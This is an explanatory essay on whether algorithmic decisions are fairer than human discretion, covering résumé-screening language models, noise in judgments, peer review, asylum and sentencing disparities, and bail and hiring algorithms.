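# Arbitrariness and Fairness in Algorithmic Decisions: Is Uniform Treatment by Machines Fairer than Human Discretion?

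## What makes a decision arbitrary?

A decision is arbitrary if it lacks a good reason, follows no rule, or could not have been predicted. People often call decisions by employers, lenders, courts and welfare offices arbitrary, since the outcome can depend on which member of staff handles the case. Many of these institutions now give part of the work to algorithms, procedures that a computer applies in the same way to everyone. This removes the luck of who decides, but it may introduce a new kind of arbitrariness, because the computer's rule can itself be baseless and a person can face the same rule at one institution after another.

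A programmer applies for a job building the parts of a website that users never see. She has three years of experience in such work and all the skills that the advertisement requires, but she has never used Docker, a tool for packaging software that it lists as preferred. One hiring manager invites her to an interview because she meets the requirements. A second manager at the same firm would have rejected her because he thinks people who haven't used Docker take too long to train. Neither manager is being unreasonable, but whether she gets an interview depends on which of them reads her file.

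Suppose the firm buys a screening algorithm, a program that scores applicants and decides or recommends who goes forward. One program handles every file, so the disagreement between the two managers no longer matters. But other firms buy the same program. Workday, a large American seller of personnel software, says more than 11,500 organizations use its products (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). One plaintiff alleges that its software blocked him from over 100 jobs before any employer had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Workday argues in court that employers make the decisions, and that each customer turns on and configures the screening features itself. A shared product will therefore be more uniform in some cases than in others.

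### How a screening algorithm works

A typical screening algorithm starts from training data: records of past applicants or employees, each with a known result, such as whether the person stayed for two years. Developers turn every record into features, which are facts in a form that a computer can handle (years of experience, or a 1 for SQL and a 0 for no SQL). A learning procedure then searches for the weights that make these features predict the known results as well as possible. For a new applicant the program multiplies each feature x by its weight w and adds up:

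score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Many systems use far more complicated formulas than this one, but they also produce a score. The employer sets a threshold, and the program recommends everyone whose score reaches it.

The threshold matters more than one might expect. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text. The models were given résumés and job descriptions directly. The researchers used 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs in India, and one of them matches the programmer above. One model, MiniMax-M3, gave that résumé an average score of 72.0 out of 100. The score fell to 59.5 when the researchers deleted three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones to the original. These scores moved in the right direction, but when the researchers asked the same model for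 a yes or no, it recommended all three versions every time.

They also found that the threshold that best reproduced each model's yes-or-no answers was 53 for MiniMax-M3 but 73 for two of the others. At a threshold of 53, all three versions of the programmer's résumé pass. At 60, the version without the required skills fails. At 75, the programmer herself fails, although she meets every requirement. A computer can apply any of these thresholds consistently, but someone still has to choose one.

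A learned rule gets its criteria from a different source than an ordinary rulebook does. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023), describes three ways to automate a decision. An organization can write down its rules and have programmers translate them into code, as when an employer's software rejects every applicant who lacks a minimum qualification. It can have a computer learn to imitate its staff's past decisions. Or it can choose an outcome it cares about and let the computer find whatever features predict it.

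People had to decide on each criterion in a written rule, and an applicant can at least ask them why. With a rule learned from outcomes, people can argue about which outcome to predict, but each criterion is there only because it improved the prediction. A rule learned by imitating past decisions can smooth out the staff's day-to-day inconsistency while copying whatever prejudices they shared. With a language model, the employer writes the instructions in plain words, but the weight given to each line of a résumé comes largely from training in which the employer had no part.

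### Unpredictable, unruly or unreasonable

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman (2022) distinguished three things people might mean when they call a decision arbitrary. They might mean that it was unpredictable, as it was for the programmer who read the advertisement, spent a weekend on her application and was then rejected over Docker. They might mean that no rule or standard constrained it, as when a manager decides by mood. Or they might mean that there was no good reason for it.

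One of these complaints can apply to a decision when another does not. Barocas and his co-authors imagine a coach who always picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Anyone who knows the coach can predict the choice, and it follows a strict rule, but the rule does not help the team win races. An experienced manager who follows no rule may still have an excellent reason for each decision.

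A fixed algorithm avoids rulelessness almost by definition, because an algorithm is a set of rules. It only partly removes unpredictability. The same file always gets the same score, but an applicant who has never seen the formula can't foresee that score any better than she could foresee a manager's mood. The algorithm also does nothing about missing reasons. If the slower runners in the training data happened to prefer red sneakers, a learning procedure may pick up the pattern and apply it to every later runner, as consistently as the coach would.

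Much then hangs on what counts as a good reason. Creel and Hellman considered reasons that serve the public and reasons that serve the applicant, and concluded that the ordinary complaint is about neither. On their reading, an employer's method is arbitrary when the available evidence suggests that it serves the employer's own aims badly compared with another method the employer could adopt. One mistaken rejection does not make a method arbitrary in this sense, because every method makes mistakes. Nor does a decision become acceptable by having such a reason: an employer who uses race as a statistical shortcut may be serving its own aims and still wrongs the applicant. (Whether arbitrariness wrongs anyone in itself is a separate moral question, and Creel and Hellman doubt that it does in an isolated case.)

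Language models complicate the claim that a computer at least treats the same case the same way. Roy and colleagues also showed their four models two résumés at once and asked for the better one. All four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, 58% more often in one model and 45% in another, and those two models picked it less than half the time when it came first. If the case is two people who want a job, the same case received different answers, though one could call this rule-following if the order of the files counts as part of the input. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of how language models decide complaints, defines arbitrariness as a decision's instability under rewording, a new order of options or re-scoring, which is close to the old complaint that managers' decisions depend on their mood.

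### Rules against whim

People worried about decisions made on a whim long before computers existed, and institutions responded with formal procedures. Civil Service World's *Northcote-Trevelyan and the journey to a 'permanent, professional and impartial civil service'* describes how Sir William Hayter, a secretary to the British Treasury in the early 1850s, entered two hopeless candidates against the ones he favoured so that patronage would look like a contest. The Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854 recommended replacing patronage with competitive examinations.

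The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic description of the kind of office that replaced such favours in *Bureaucracy*, published after he died in 1920. Its officials keep written files and follow general rules that a newcomer can learn, and people can appeal from a lower office to a higher one. An agency sets general rules for the matters under its authority instead of issuing a new command for each case. Weber contrasted this with government through "individual privileges and bestowals of favor".

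Barocas and his co-authors draw on Weber to argue that a program that takes over the work of a whole decision procedure should meet that procedure's standards, including the duty to give reasons and correct errors. They are answering a common defence of machine learning, which is that human minds are black boxes too, and often more biased ones, so nobody should ask more of a computer than of a person. They think this is the wrong comparison, because banks, universities and large employers rarely leave such decisions to one person's judgment. These institutions have formal procedures, several people with set roles, and some way for applicants to challenge mistakes, because individual minds are opaque and erratic.

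The comparison seems right for a bank or a benefits office. It is weaker for a small firm where one manager skims résumés, because the program replaces one person's judgment. Barocas and colleagues also grant that bureaucracies can be as capricious and inscrutable as individuals, and more dehumanizing.

Rules never settle everything, and discretion is a decision-maker's freedom to use their own judgment in the cases left open. Discretion is easily confused with arbitrariness, but *Opacity as Authority* (2025) points out that the two are close to opposites in law, because the law allows a discretionary act to go without stated grounds, whereas an arbitrary act evades a requirement that applies to it.

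Discretion also lets people act on relevant facts that rules leave out. Barocas and colleagues cite an automated system that assessed whether sick people qualified for a state-funded carer. One field on the form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one person had none because the person was an amputee. This followed the form but defeated its purpose. The assessor could see the problem in person, but the system had no way to take it into account.

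### Consistency, accuracy and fairness

Arguments about algorithms often conflate consistency, accuracy and fairness. Consistency means giving the same case the same answer. Accuracy means giving the right answer, which in hiring means picking the people who would do the job well. Fairness is harder to define, but for now it can mean that nobody's chances depend on something that shouldn't count.

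A decision process can be consistent, accurate or fair without being the other two. The sneaker coach is consistent, but picks the wrong runners, and for a reason that shouldn't count. A hiring panel that decides 95 of 100 cases correctly is accurate, but it is neither consistent nor fair if its few mistakes depend on the order of the files and always fall on applicants from the same ethnic minority. An employer who tosses a coin for each applicant is fair, if fairness means giving everyone an equal chance, but would choose different people tomorrow and ignores who can do the work.

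Real systems show milder versions of these splits. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each résumé in five styles, including bullet points, paragraphs and AI-polished prose, keeping the qualifications the same. When the style changed, a simple keyword-matching program reversed its ranking of two candidates in only 4% of comparisons, but it ranked the stronger candidate first just 49% of the time, about the same as chance. The most accurate language model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked the stronger candidate first 78% of the time but reversed 30% of its rankings when the style changed.

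The consistency test was easy for the keyword matcher to pass because the rewritten résumés kept many of the key phrases, and the language models in this experiment were small and well behind the current best. The figures still show why a consistent screener need not be a good one. But consistency and quality are not entirely separate, because a screener that always preferred the stronger candidate would never reverse its choice when one candidate really was stronger.

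Larger models are more accurate, but accuracy alone does not make them fair. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4, the most accurate of nine models, chose the better-qualified candidate in 96% of pairs. When the candidates were equally qualified and the models could decline to choose, most models still picked one in more than a tenth of the pairs, sometimes citing "better formatting" when the resumes were formatted alike. When forced to choose, several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, favoured some combinations of race and sex over others, generally choosing white men least. The researchers write that a model can be "valid yet unfair, or consistent yet invalid", where "valid" roughly means accurate.

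Two intuitions about the programmer's case conflict. The first is that she should get the same answer whichever manager opens her file. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) treats this kind of consistency as a condition of fairness in the courts: a judge should decide the same way when given the same information, and different judges should agree on similar information. Someone who shares this intuition will see replacing the two managers with one program as progress, even before asking how good the program is. The second intuition is that the managers' disagreement gives her another chance. If one manager has a foolish rule about Docker, she can apply to someone else, unless every firm has bought a program with the same rule.

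## How much do human decisions depend on who decides?

The two hiring managers who disagree about Docker might be an unusual pair. The frequency of such disagreement is hard to measure because an employer or a court normally decides each case once, and nobody learns what a colleague would have decided. Researchers can instead give the same case to several people who work independently, or study offices that assign cases at random. Over hundreds of randomly assigned cases, each person should receive about equally strong ones, so a large gap in results must come from the people deciding.

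### Bias and noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein built their book *Noise* (2021) on a distinction between two kinds of error. Bias is error that leans the same way on average. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman calls the equation that joins them "completely trivial", but also extremely important:

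mean squared error = bias² + noise²

To get the mean squared error, square every error and take the average. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, so noise² is their variance. Noise then splits again:

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is the difference between people's average judgments, as when one judge is harsher overall than another. Pattern noise is the difference in how they respond to particular cases, after accounting for those averages.

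Suppose two judges each sentence the same two defendants, and the right sentence for both defendants is 5 years.

| | Defendant 1 | Defendant 2 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4 years | 6 years | 5 years |
| Judge B | 8 years | 6 years | 7 years |

The errors are −1, +1, +3 and +1 years. They average 1, so the bias is one year too many. The mean squared error is (1 + 1 + 9 + 1) / 4 = 3, and subtracting the squared bias of 1 leaves a noise variance of 2. Level noise contributes 1 of this, because the judges' averages of 5 and 7 years each differ from the overall average of 6 by one year. Pattern noise contributes the other 1, because Judge A gives the first defendant one year less than A's own average and the second one year more, while Judge B does the reverse.

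If a rule that gives everyone 6 years replaced both judges, it would keep their bias, because 6 is their average, but remove the noise. The mean squared error would fall from 3 to 1. A rule that gives everyone 8 years would be just as consistent, but its mean squared error would be 9, three times the judges'.

The equation treats a year too many and a year too few as equally bad, which many people would dispute for criminal sentences. Its practical advantage is that researchers can measure noise, though not bias, without knowing the right answer. Even if nobody knew that 5 years was correct, anyone could see that the judges were four years apart on the first defendant. Most studies of inconsistency therefore measure how often luck changed the result, without establishing which result was right.

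Kahneman became interested in noise through an insurance company. According to *Noise*, the company wrote realistic cases and had its underwriters, who set the price of policies, assess them independently. Executives expected two underwriters with the same file to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, as if one underwriter quoted $9,500 and another $16,700. These errors don't cancel out for the insurer, because a price that is too high loses the customer and one that is too low loses money. Kahneman told *Behavioral Scientist* that he was impressed by the amount of noise, but mostly by how little people knew about it.

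### One paper, two committees

Some of the cleanest tests come from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference where committees of researchers decide which papers to accept. In 2014 its chairs picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each one to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but they had only 22 in common.

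The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with 35% if they had accepted the same share at random. Again, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The overall disagreement rate is much lower than half because committees reject most papers, and every shared rejection counts as agreement.

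Cortes and Lawrence also split the 2014 scores in a way that closely matches the noise equation. They modelled each score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality of the paper that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + this reviewer's particular view of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. The second is for leniency, which is level noise, and the third is for the reviewer's particular view of a paper, which is pattern noise, so pattern noise was about five times as large. Adjusting the scores of harsh reviewers, as NeurIPS has done for years, can therefore correct only the smaller source of noise. A conference can't remove a reviewer's opinion of one paper without discarding the review.

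Newer measurements look similar. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares reviews for 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in several disciplines. When one reviewer scored one paper above another, an independent reviewer agreed 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

It is less clear whether luck is playing a larger role over time. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, to estimate that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) found that decisions are becoming less consistent. In its simulations, new reviewers would accept 56% of the same papers if the 2023 conference were rerun, but only 47% for the 2027 conference. Random selection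 would accept 32% of the same papers. The two results are compatible because the Arbuzov paper used the ratings reviewers gave before any discussion, while Huang used final scores. The Arbuzov paper also found no trend in final scores through 2025.

Their explanation is that fewer papers stood out in 2025 than in 2023, so more decisions depended on ordinary differences of opinion. They do not think reviewers became more erratic, because the scores that a typical paper received were at least as close together in 2025 as in 2023. For 2027, they mainly blame a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper. They also simulated how reviewers shift their scores during discussion, without giving the simulated reviewers any new information about the papers. The simulated reviewers agreed more, but the share of selected papers that belonged among the best fell from 61% to 58% for 2025.

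### Asylum and disability claims

The stakes are much higher in asylum cases, where a wrong refusal can send someone back to be killed. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed about 133,000 decisions by American asylum officers and 140,000 by immigration judges. Within an office or court, cases are assigned more or less at random. The researchers compared officials in the same office or court who decided claims from the same country, concentrating on countries whose nationals often win asylum.

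In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another. In one regional asylum office, officers' approval rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%, and one officer decided 273 Chinese cases without approving any. In another office, though, only one of 64 officers had an approval rate that differed from the office's average by more than half of that average. The researchers think training and supervision could well explain why some offices were so consistent. Human decisions therefore don't have to vary as much as they did in Miami.

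Comparing approval rates probably understates the noise in judges' decisions, because it captures only differences in how lenient judges are on average. Two judges could each approve 40% of claims and still disagree about which ones to approve.

The gaps between judges have persisted. TRAC, a research project that collects court records, reports in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) that over about six years, judges' approval rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. These ranges call for more caution than the Miami comparison because they don't hold nationality fixed, some judges hear more detained or unrepresented people than others, and the highest and lowest rates among many judges will always look far apart.

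Since then, asylum denials have risen across the whole system. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026, after 279 judges had resigned or lost their jobs in under two years. Of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout the period since fiscal 2021, three-quarters now deny a larger share than they did then. When judges deny nearly every case, their denial rates can differ less, so future studies may find them more consistent. If many of the people they refuse qualify for asylum, that consistency won't make the decisions fairer, just as it doesn't for the rule that gives everyone 8 years.

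Taylor, in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, describes "déjà vu" about such disparities in government agencies. Disability benefits are another example. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, matched applicants for American disability insurance to the examiners who handled their claims. They estimated that 23% of applicants were marginal, meaning that a lenient examiner would approve them and a strict one would not. Their main question was whether benefits discourage work, and they used the luck of assignment as a natural experiment to answer it. Others have studied bail with the same method, which works only because judges release different shares of similar defendants.

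### The hungry judges

One person can also decide the same case differently at different times, which Kahneman and his co-authors call occasion noise. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. The most famous evidence for occasion noise is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of 1,112 Israeli parole rulings. Judges ruled in prisoners' favor about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a meal break. The researchers cautiously suggested mental depletion as the cause, though most people remember the study as being about hunger.

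This reading holds only if the order of cases was unrelated to their strength. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed lawyers, a parole judge, and court and prison staff, who told them that the order was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually went last. Those prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and his co-authors replied that the decline remained when they controlled for lawyers, but Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, notes that they did not say whether it was still as large.

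Glöckner found that scheduling could also explain the drop in favourable rulings before breaks. Favourable rulings took about 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, so a sensible judge with five minutes left would avoid starting a case that looked long. In his simulation, 12% of favourable cases would fit into those five minutes, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. The last cases before each break were therefore mostly refusals, although the simulated judge never tired and decided every case correctly. The simulated drop was about as steep as the real one. This explanation requires judges to guess roughly how long the next case will take, and the original researchers say judges knew nothing about it in advance. Without any such foresight, Glöckner could still produce a drop of about 15%, because the original analysis left out the last 5% of cases in each session.

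Two of the original researchers have since studied the same setting with new data. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 rulings, including those at the end of each session, and found a decline from 60% to around 30%. The decline persisted when they controlled for whether a lawyer was present, and they found little sign that judges planned their sessions in the way Glöckner described. But they rely on officials' statements that the prison service ordered cases at random, which contradicts what Weinshall-Margel and Shapard were told. The near-total collapse in the original study was probably largely an artefact of how cases were ordered and counted. A smaller effect may well be real, but the study is weak evidence that hunger was the cause, and much weaker evidence of inconsistency than the asylum data.

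### Is it only reasonable disagreement?

Perhaps some of this variation is not a fault, because hard cases have no single right answer and two competent people can reasonably disagree about the same file. The immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky, whose response to *Refugee Roulette* is the subject of Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, argued that people sometimes have to live with inconsistency, and warned against drastic attempts to fix it. Differences in the merits of cases explain little of the variation between judges. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* points out that asylum decisions naturally vary with the merits, but random assignment gives each judge a similar mix of strong and weak claims.

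The 2021 NeurIPS experiment allows a rough test of how much disagreement comes from borderline cases. The researchers who made the recommendations also marked which ones could have gone the other way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted those cases as agreement, the disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16%, so borderline cases explain a little under a third of the disagreement. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous, but in opposite directions. Reviewers in a committee talk to each other, so their unanimity is weaker evidence than it would be if they had judged separately, but they evidently didn't think reasonable people would differ on these papers.

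Reasonable disagreement is an even less convincing explanation for the gap in Miami. If the two judges saw equally strong Colombian claims, at least 83% of those applicants (88 minus 5) would have won with one judge and lost with the other. It is hard to believe that so many claims were borderline. The gap doesn't show which judge was wrong. As Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out, a judge with an unusually high approval rate may be deciding fairly while stricter judges lower the average.

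The objection is stronger where people are choosing among good candidates. Cortes and Lawrence followed the 2014 papers for seven years and found no significant correlation between the scores of accepted papers and how often other researchers cited them. Among rejected papers there was a correlation, with lower scores going with fewer citations. Reviewers could recognize weak papers, it seems, but their ranking of the good ones said little about later influence. (Citations are a crude measure of quality, as they admit.)

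They also warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake, because committees that chose papers by the number of references would be consistent, like a coach who picks runners by their sneakers. They suggest that since any process will make mistakes, some variation may be useful because it can keep one type of paper from being rejected every time.

### Sentencing by the table

The United States tried for two decades to remove this kind of luck from its federal courts. Before the reform, a federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 created a commission to write guidelines, which took effect in 1987. They are essentially a table with 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence, six columns for the defendant's criminal record, and a range of months in each cell. At offence level 20 with little or no record, the range is 33 to 41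 months. A judge needed special circumstances to go outside the range.

The sentencing guidelines modestly reduced the differences between judges. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) estimated that the expected gap between two typical judges' average sentences fell from about 17% just before the guidelines to about 11% in the years after.

In January 2005 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the sentencing guidelines could no longer be mandatory. *Implementing 18 U.S.C. § 3553(a)(6) After Booker* (2006) explains that the Court held it unconstitutional for the guidelines to require judges to lengthen sentences because of facts that no jury had found beyond a reasonable doubt. Judges still had to consult the guidelines but no longer had to follow them. In 2007 the Court gave sentencing judges more discretion by telling appeal courts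 to defer to them and allowing them to reject the commission's policy choices.

Differences between judges grew again after *Booker* made the sentencing guidelines advisory. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked almost 400,000 defendants to the judges who sentenced them and found that disparities between judges had doubled since the change. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019), which compared judges working in the same city, cited its own earlier conclusion that outcomes "increasingly depend[ed] upon the judge". It is less clear whether racial disparities also rose. The studies reviewed in *Free at Last?* disagree, and differences between judges can grow without any increase in bias against a group.

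Critics of the guidelines have long argued that they moved discretion to prosecutors instead of removing it. If the table fixes the sentence for each offence, whoever chooses the offence has a large say in the sentence. A prosecutor can decide which charges to bring and which to drop in return for a guilty plea. Some charges also carry a mandatory minimum sentence set by Congress, which still binds judges after *Booker*. Yang found signs that prosecutors' use of these charges depended on which judge had the case.

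Nobody knows exactly how much discretion moved from judges to prosecutors, because the records show the charge a prosecutor filed but not the charge another prosecutor would have filed in the same case. If prosecutors' charging varied as much as judges' sentencing once did, two similar defendants could receive different sentences even from judges who both followed the sentencing table exactly.

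## Do algorithms decide better than people?

A sentencing table can make judges agree more, but agreement is worth little if the table is wrong. To learn whether a formula decides better than a person, researchers need to check the decisions of both against an outcome, such as whether a released defendant came back to court. Psychologists were running these comparisons decades before machine learning became common.

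### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing two ways to forecast outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. In clinical prediction, an expert looks over the facts and forms a judgment. In statistical prediction, a formula combines the facts in a fixed way. Meehl gathered about twenty studies that had tried both, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert.

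Later reviewers mostly agreed with him. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) quotes a 2001 survey by Reid Hastie and Robyn Dawes, who concluded that expert judgments are "virtually never better than a mechanical judgment rule". The noise equation suggests this is partly because a formula adds no noise, so even a crude one can beat an expert if its bias is small enough.

Studies that compare the accuracy of algorithms and people work best when researchers can see how every case turned out. This is difficult with courts and employers, because their decisions determine which outcomes researchers can see.

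### Bail in New York

When police in New York City arrest someone, a judge may have to decide whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court, so the decision depended on a prediction. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied about 750,000 of these cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict this risk from facts such as the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race. Then they compared its choices with the judges' on cases outside its training data.

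Researchers see outcomes only for the defendants whom judges released, which is known as the selective-labels problem. Suppose a judge jailed a man, but the algorithm recommends releasing him because released men with the same charge and record came back to court. The judge may have noticed something that isn't in the file, such as how the man behaved at the hearing. If judges often jail people for such good reasons, the released men were safer than he is, and the algorithm underestimates his risk.

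Differences between judges, which were the problem in the asylum courts, help researchers here because New York also assigns cases more or less at random. Suppose two judges each get 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to return. The algorithm then chooses the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The researchers know whether each of the 90 returned, so they don't have to guess what a jailed person would have done. If seven of those ten failed to return, only 11 failures remain among the 80 people still free, so the algorithm has done better than the strict judge, who had 14.

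The real algorithm also beat the stricter judges in this kind of comparison. But the method can only test whom to jail among the people a lenient judge released, not whom to release among the people a lenient judge jailed.

The study's best-known figures come from a simulation that does both, by ranking all defendants by predicted risk and releasing those at the bottom of the list. For people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to estimate outcomes from released defendants with similar records, and they checked how far hidden differences might mislead them. With the same number of people in jail, crime fell by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, with no more crime than before, the city could jail up to 41.9% fewer people, or about 58 for every 100 whom the judges jailed. ("Crime" in these figures means failing to appear in court, though Kleinberg and his co-authors found reductions for every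 category of crime, including violent crime.)

This is strong evidence about accuracy, but the evidence about fairness is weaker. In the simulations, the gains were possible even with smaller racial disparities in who went to jail. But an algorithm that never uses race can still recommend jail for more Black defendants than equally risky white ones, because other facts in the file are correlated with race.

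Judges may also care about things the algorithm ignores, so a departure from its ranking is not necessarily a mistake. In a 2024 paper covered by Courthouse News, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics. Many judges may still make no such mistakes.

### A crowd against a court program

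Algorithms that researchers build to test an idea may be much better than the ones courts buy. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College asked 400 people online to each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predict who would commit another crime within two years. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the participants' pooled predictions were right for 67% of defendants and COMPAS's for 65.2%, which is not a statistically significant difference. The participants had seven facts about each defendant, while COMPAS had 137.

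The 400 participants made 20,000 predictions about 1,000 defendants, so each pooled prediction combined the views of about 20 people, which cancelled out much of their individual noise. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* also compares algorithms with single people, and concludes that an algorithm is more accurate than an individual and as good as a group of 20. A defendant at a bail hearing normally faces one judge, so the comparison with individuals seems closer to what courts do. But judges have training and see more than seven facts. The online participants also learned after each prediction whether it was right, and judges rarely get such quick feedback.

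Dressel and Farid's result is therefore weak evidence that people predict as well as algorithms in general, but good evidence that COMPAS isn't very accurate. Its predictions were wrong for about a third of the defendants. They also cite a review in which eight of nine such programs failed to predict accurately. The crowd and COMPAS were about equally accurate but agreed on only 69.2% of defendants, so a court that switched from one to the other would change its prediction for nearly a third of them.

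Even a very accurate program can predict the wrong thing. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records mostly show whom the police arrested. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, people who live there will be arrested more often for the same behaviour. A program that predicts arrests perfectly will then rate them as more dangerous than they are.

### Choosing whom to interview

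Hiring has the same two problems. Employers don't learn how rejected applicants would have done, and nobody has a perfect measure of a good employee. Li and colleagues studied how a Fortune 500 company chose people for first interviews for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They compared its recruiters with two algorithms that both estimated each applicant's chance of being hired after an interview.

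One algorithm simply picked the applicants with the highest estimates. The other gave a bonus to applicants about whom its estimate was uncertain:

score = estimated chance of being hired + bonus for uncertainty

Suppose the company has interviewed hundreds of graduates of a large university, and the algorithm puts an applicant from there at 20%, give or take 2 points. It has interviewed very few people from a small college, so the estimate for an applicant from there is 17%, give or take 8 points. The ordinary algorithm picks the first applicant. An algorithm that adds a bonus equal to the margin of error scores them 22 and 25, and picks the second. The company may lose a little on this choice, which statisticians call exploration, but it learns something about graduates of the small college that it can use later.

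| Who chooses the interviewees | Share of interviewees later hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Algorithm without the bonus | 32% | 4.2% |
| Algorithm with the bonus | 27% | 24.3% |

Both algorithms were far better than the recruiters at picking people the company would hire, and both chose more women. But one cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, while the other more than doubled it. The bonus lowered the hiring rate by 5 percentage points, but the rate was still well above the recruiters' 10%. Whether an algorithm is fairer than the recruiters, as measured by the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, depends on a design choice that has little to do with consistency.

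These hiring rates are estimates, because nobody knows whether the company would have hired the people it never interviewed. Li and colleagues inferred their outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar résumés. This inference is safer than it would be for bail, since the recruiters did not meet the applicants and knew little about them beyond their résumés. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those who got past a strict recruiter did no better than those who got past a lenient one. If strict recruiters had been good at spotting talent, their picks should have done better. Among the people the company interviewed, how likely recruiters were to pick someone was almost unrelated to whether the company hired that person.

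The algorithm's target, whether an applicant was hired, deserves more suspicion. Applicants are hired when the company's interviewers like them and they accept the offer, so an algorithm with this target can learn the interviewers' tastes. Li and colleagues cite an ethnographic study of elite firms in which a recruiter said of one candidate, "She plays squash. Anyone who plays squash I love". An algorithm trained on that recruiter's choices could learn to look for squash players, and would appear accurate as long as she kept hiring them. The researchers could check job ratings and promotions for a small group of employees, and their algorithms' scores tracked these better than scores from a model that imitated the recruiters. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check covers only people who got the job.

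### From simulation to practice

The gains in bail and résumé screening come from simulations that assume everyone follows the algorithm's advice. New York adopted a new bail algorithm (Ludwig and Mullainathan 2021), but judges often override the recommendations they receive. Overrides can shrink the gains, or add to them if the judges know something important that the algorithm doesn't. Experiments with real applicants avoid some of this guesswork.

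Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) reports an experiment covering about 70,000 applications to a recruitment company for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the human recruiters and could adapt its follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standardized test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and made the hiring decision, so the experiment compares two ways of gathering information rather than human and algorithmic decisions.

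Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, a relative increase of 12%, or about one more offer for every hundred applicants. This increase occurred in actual hiring, but it is much smaller than the simulated tripling of the hiring rate in résumé screening. The two tasks are too different to compare directly. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

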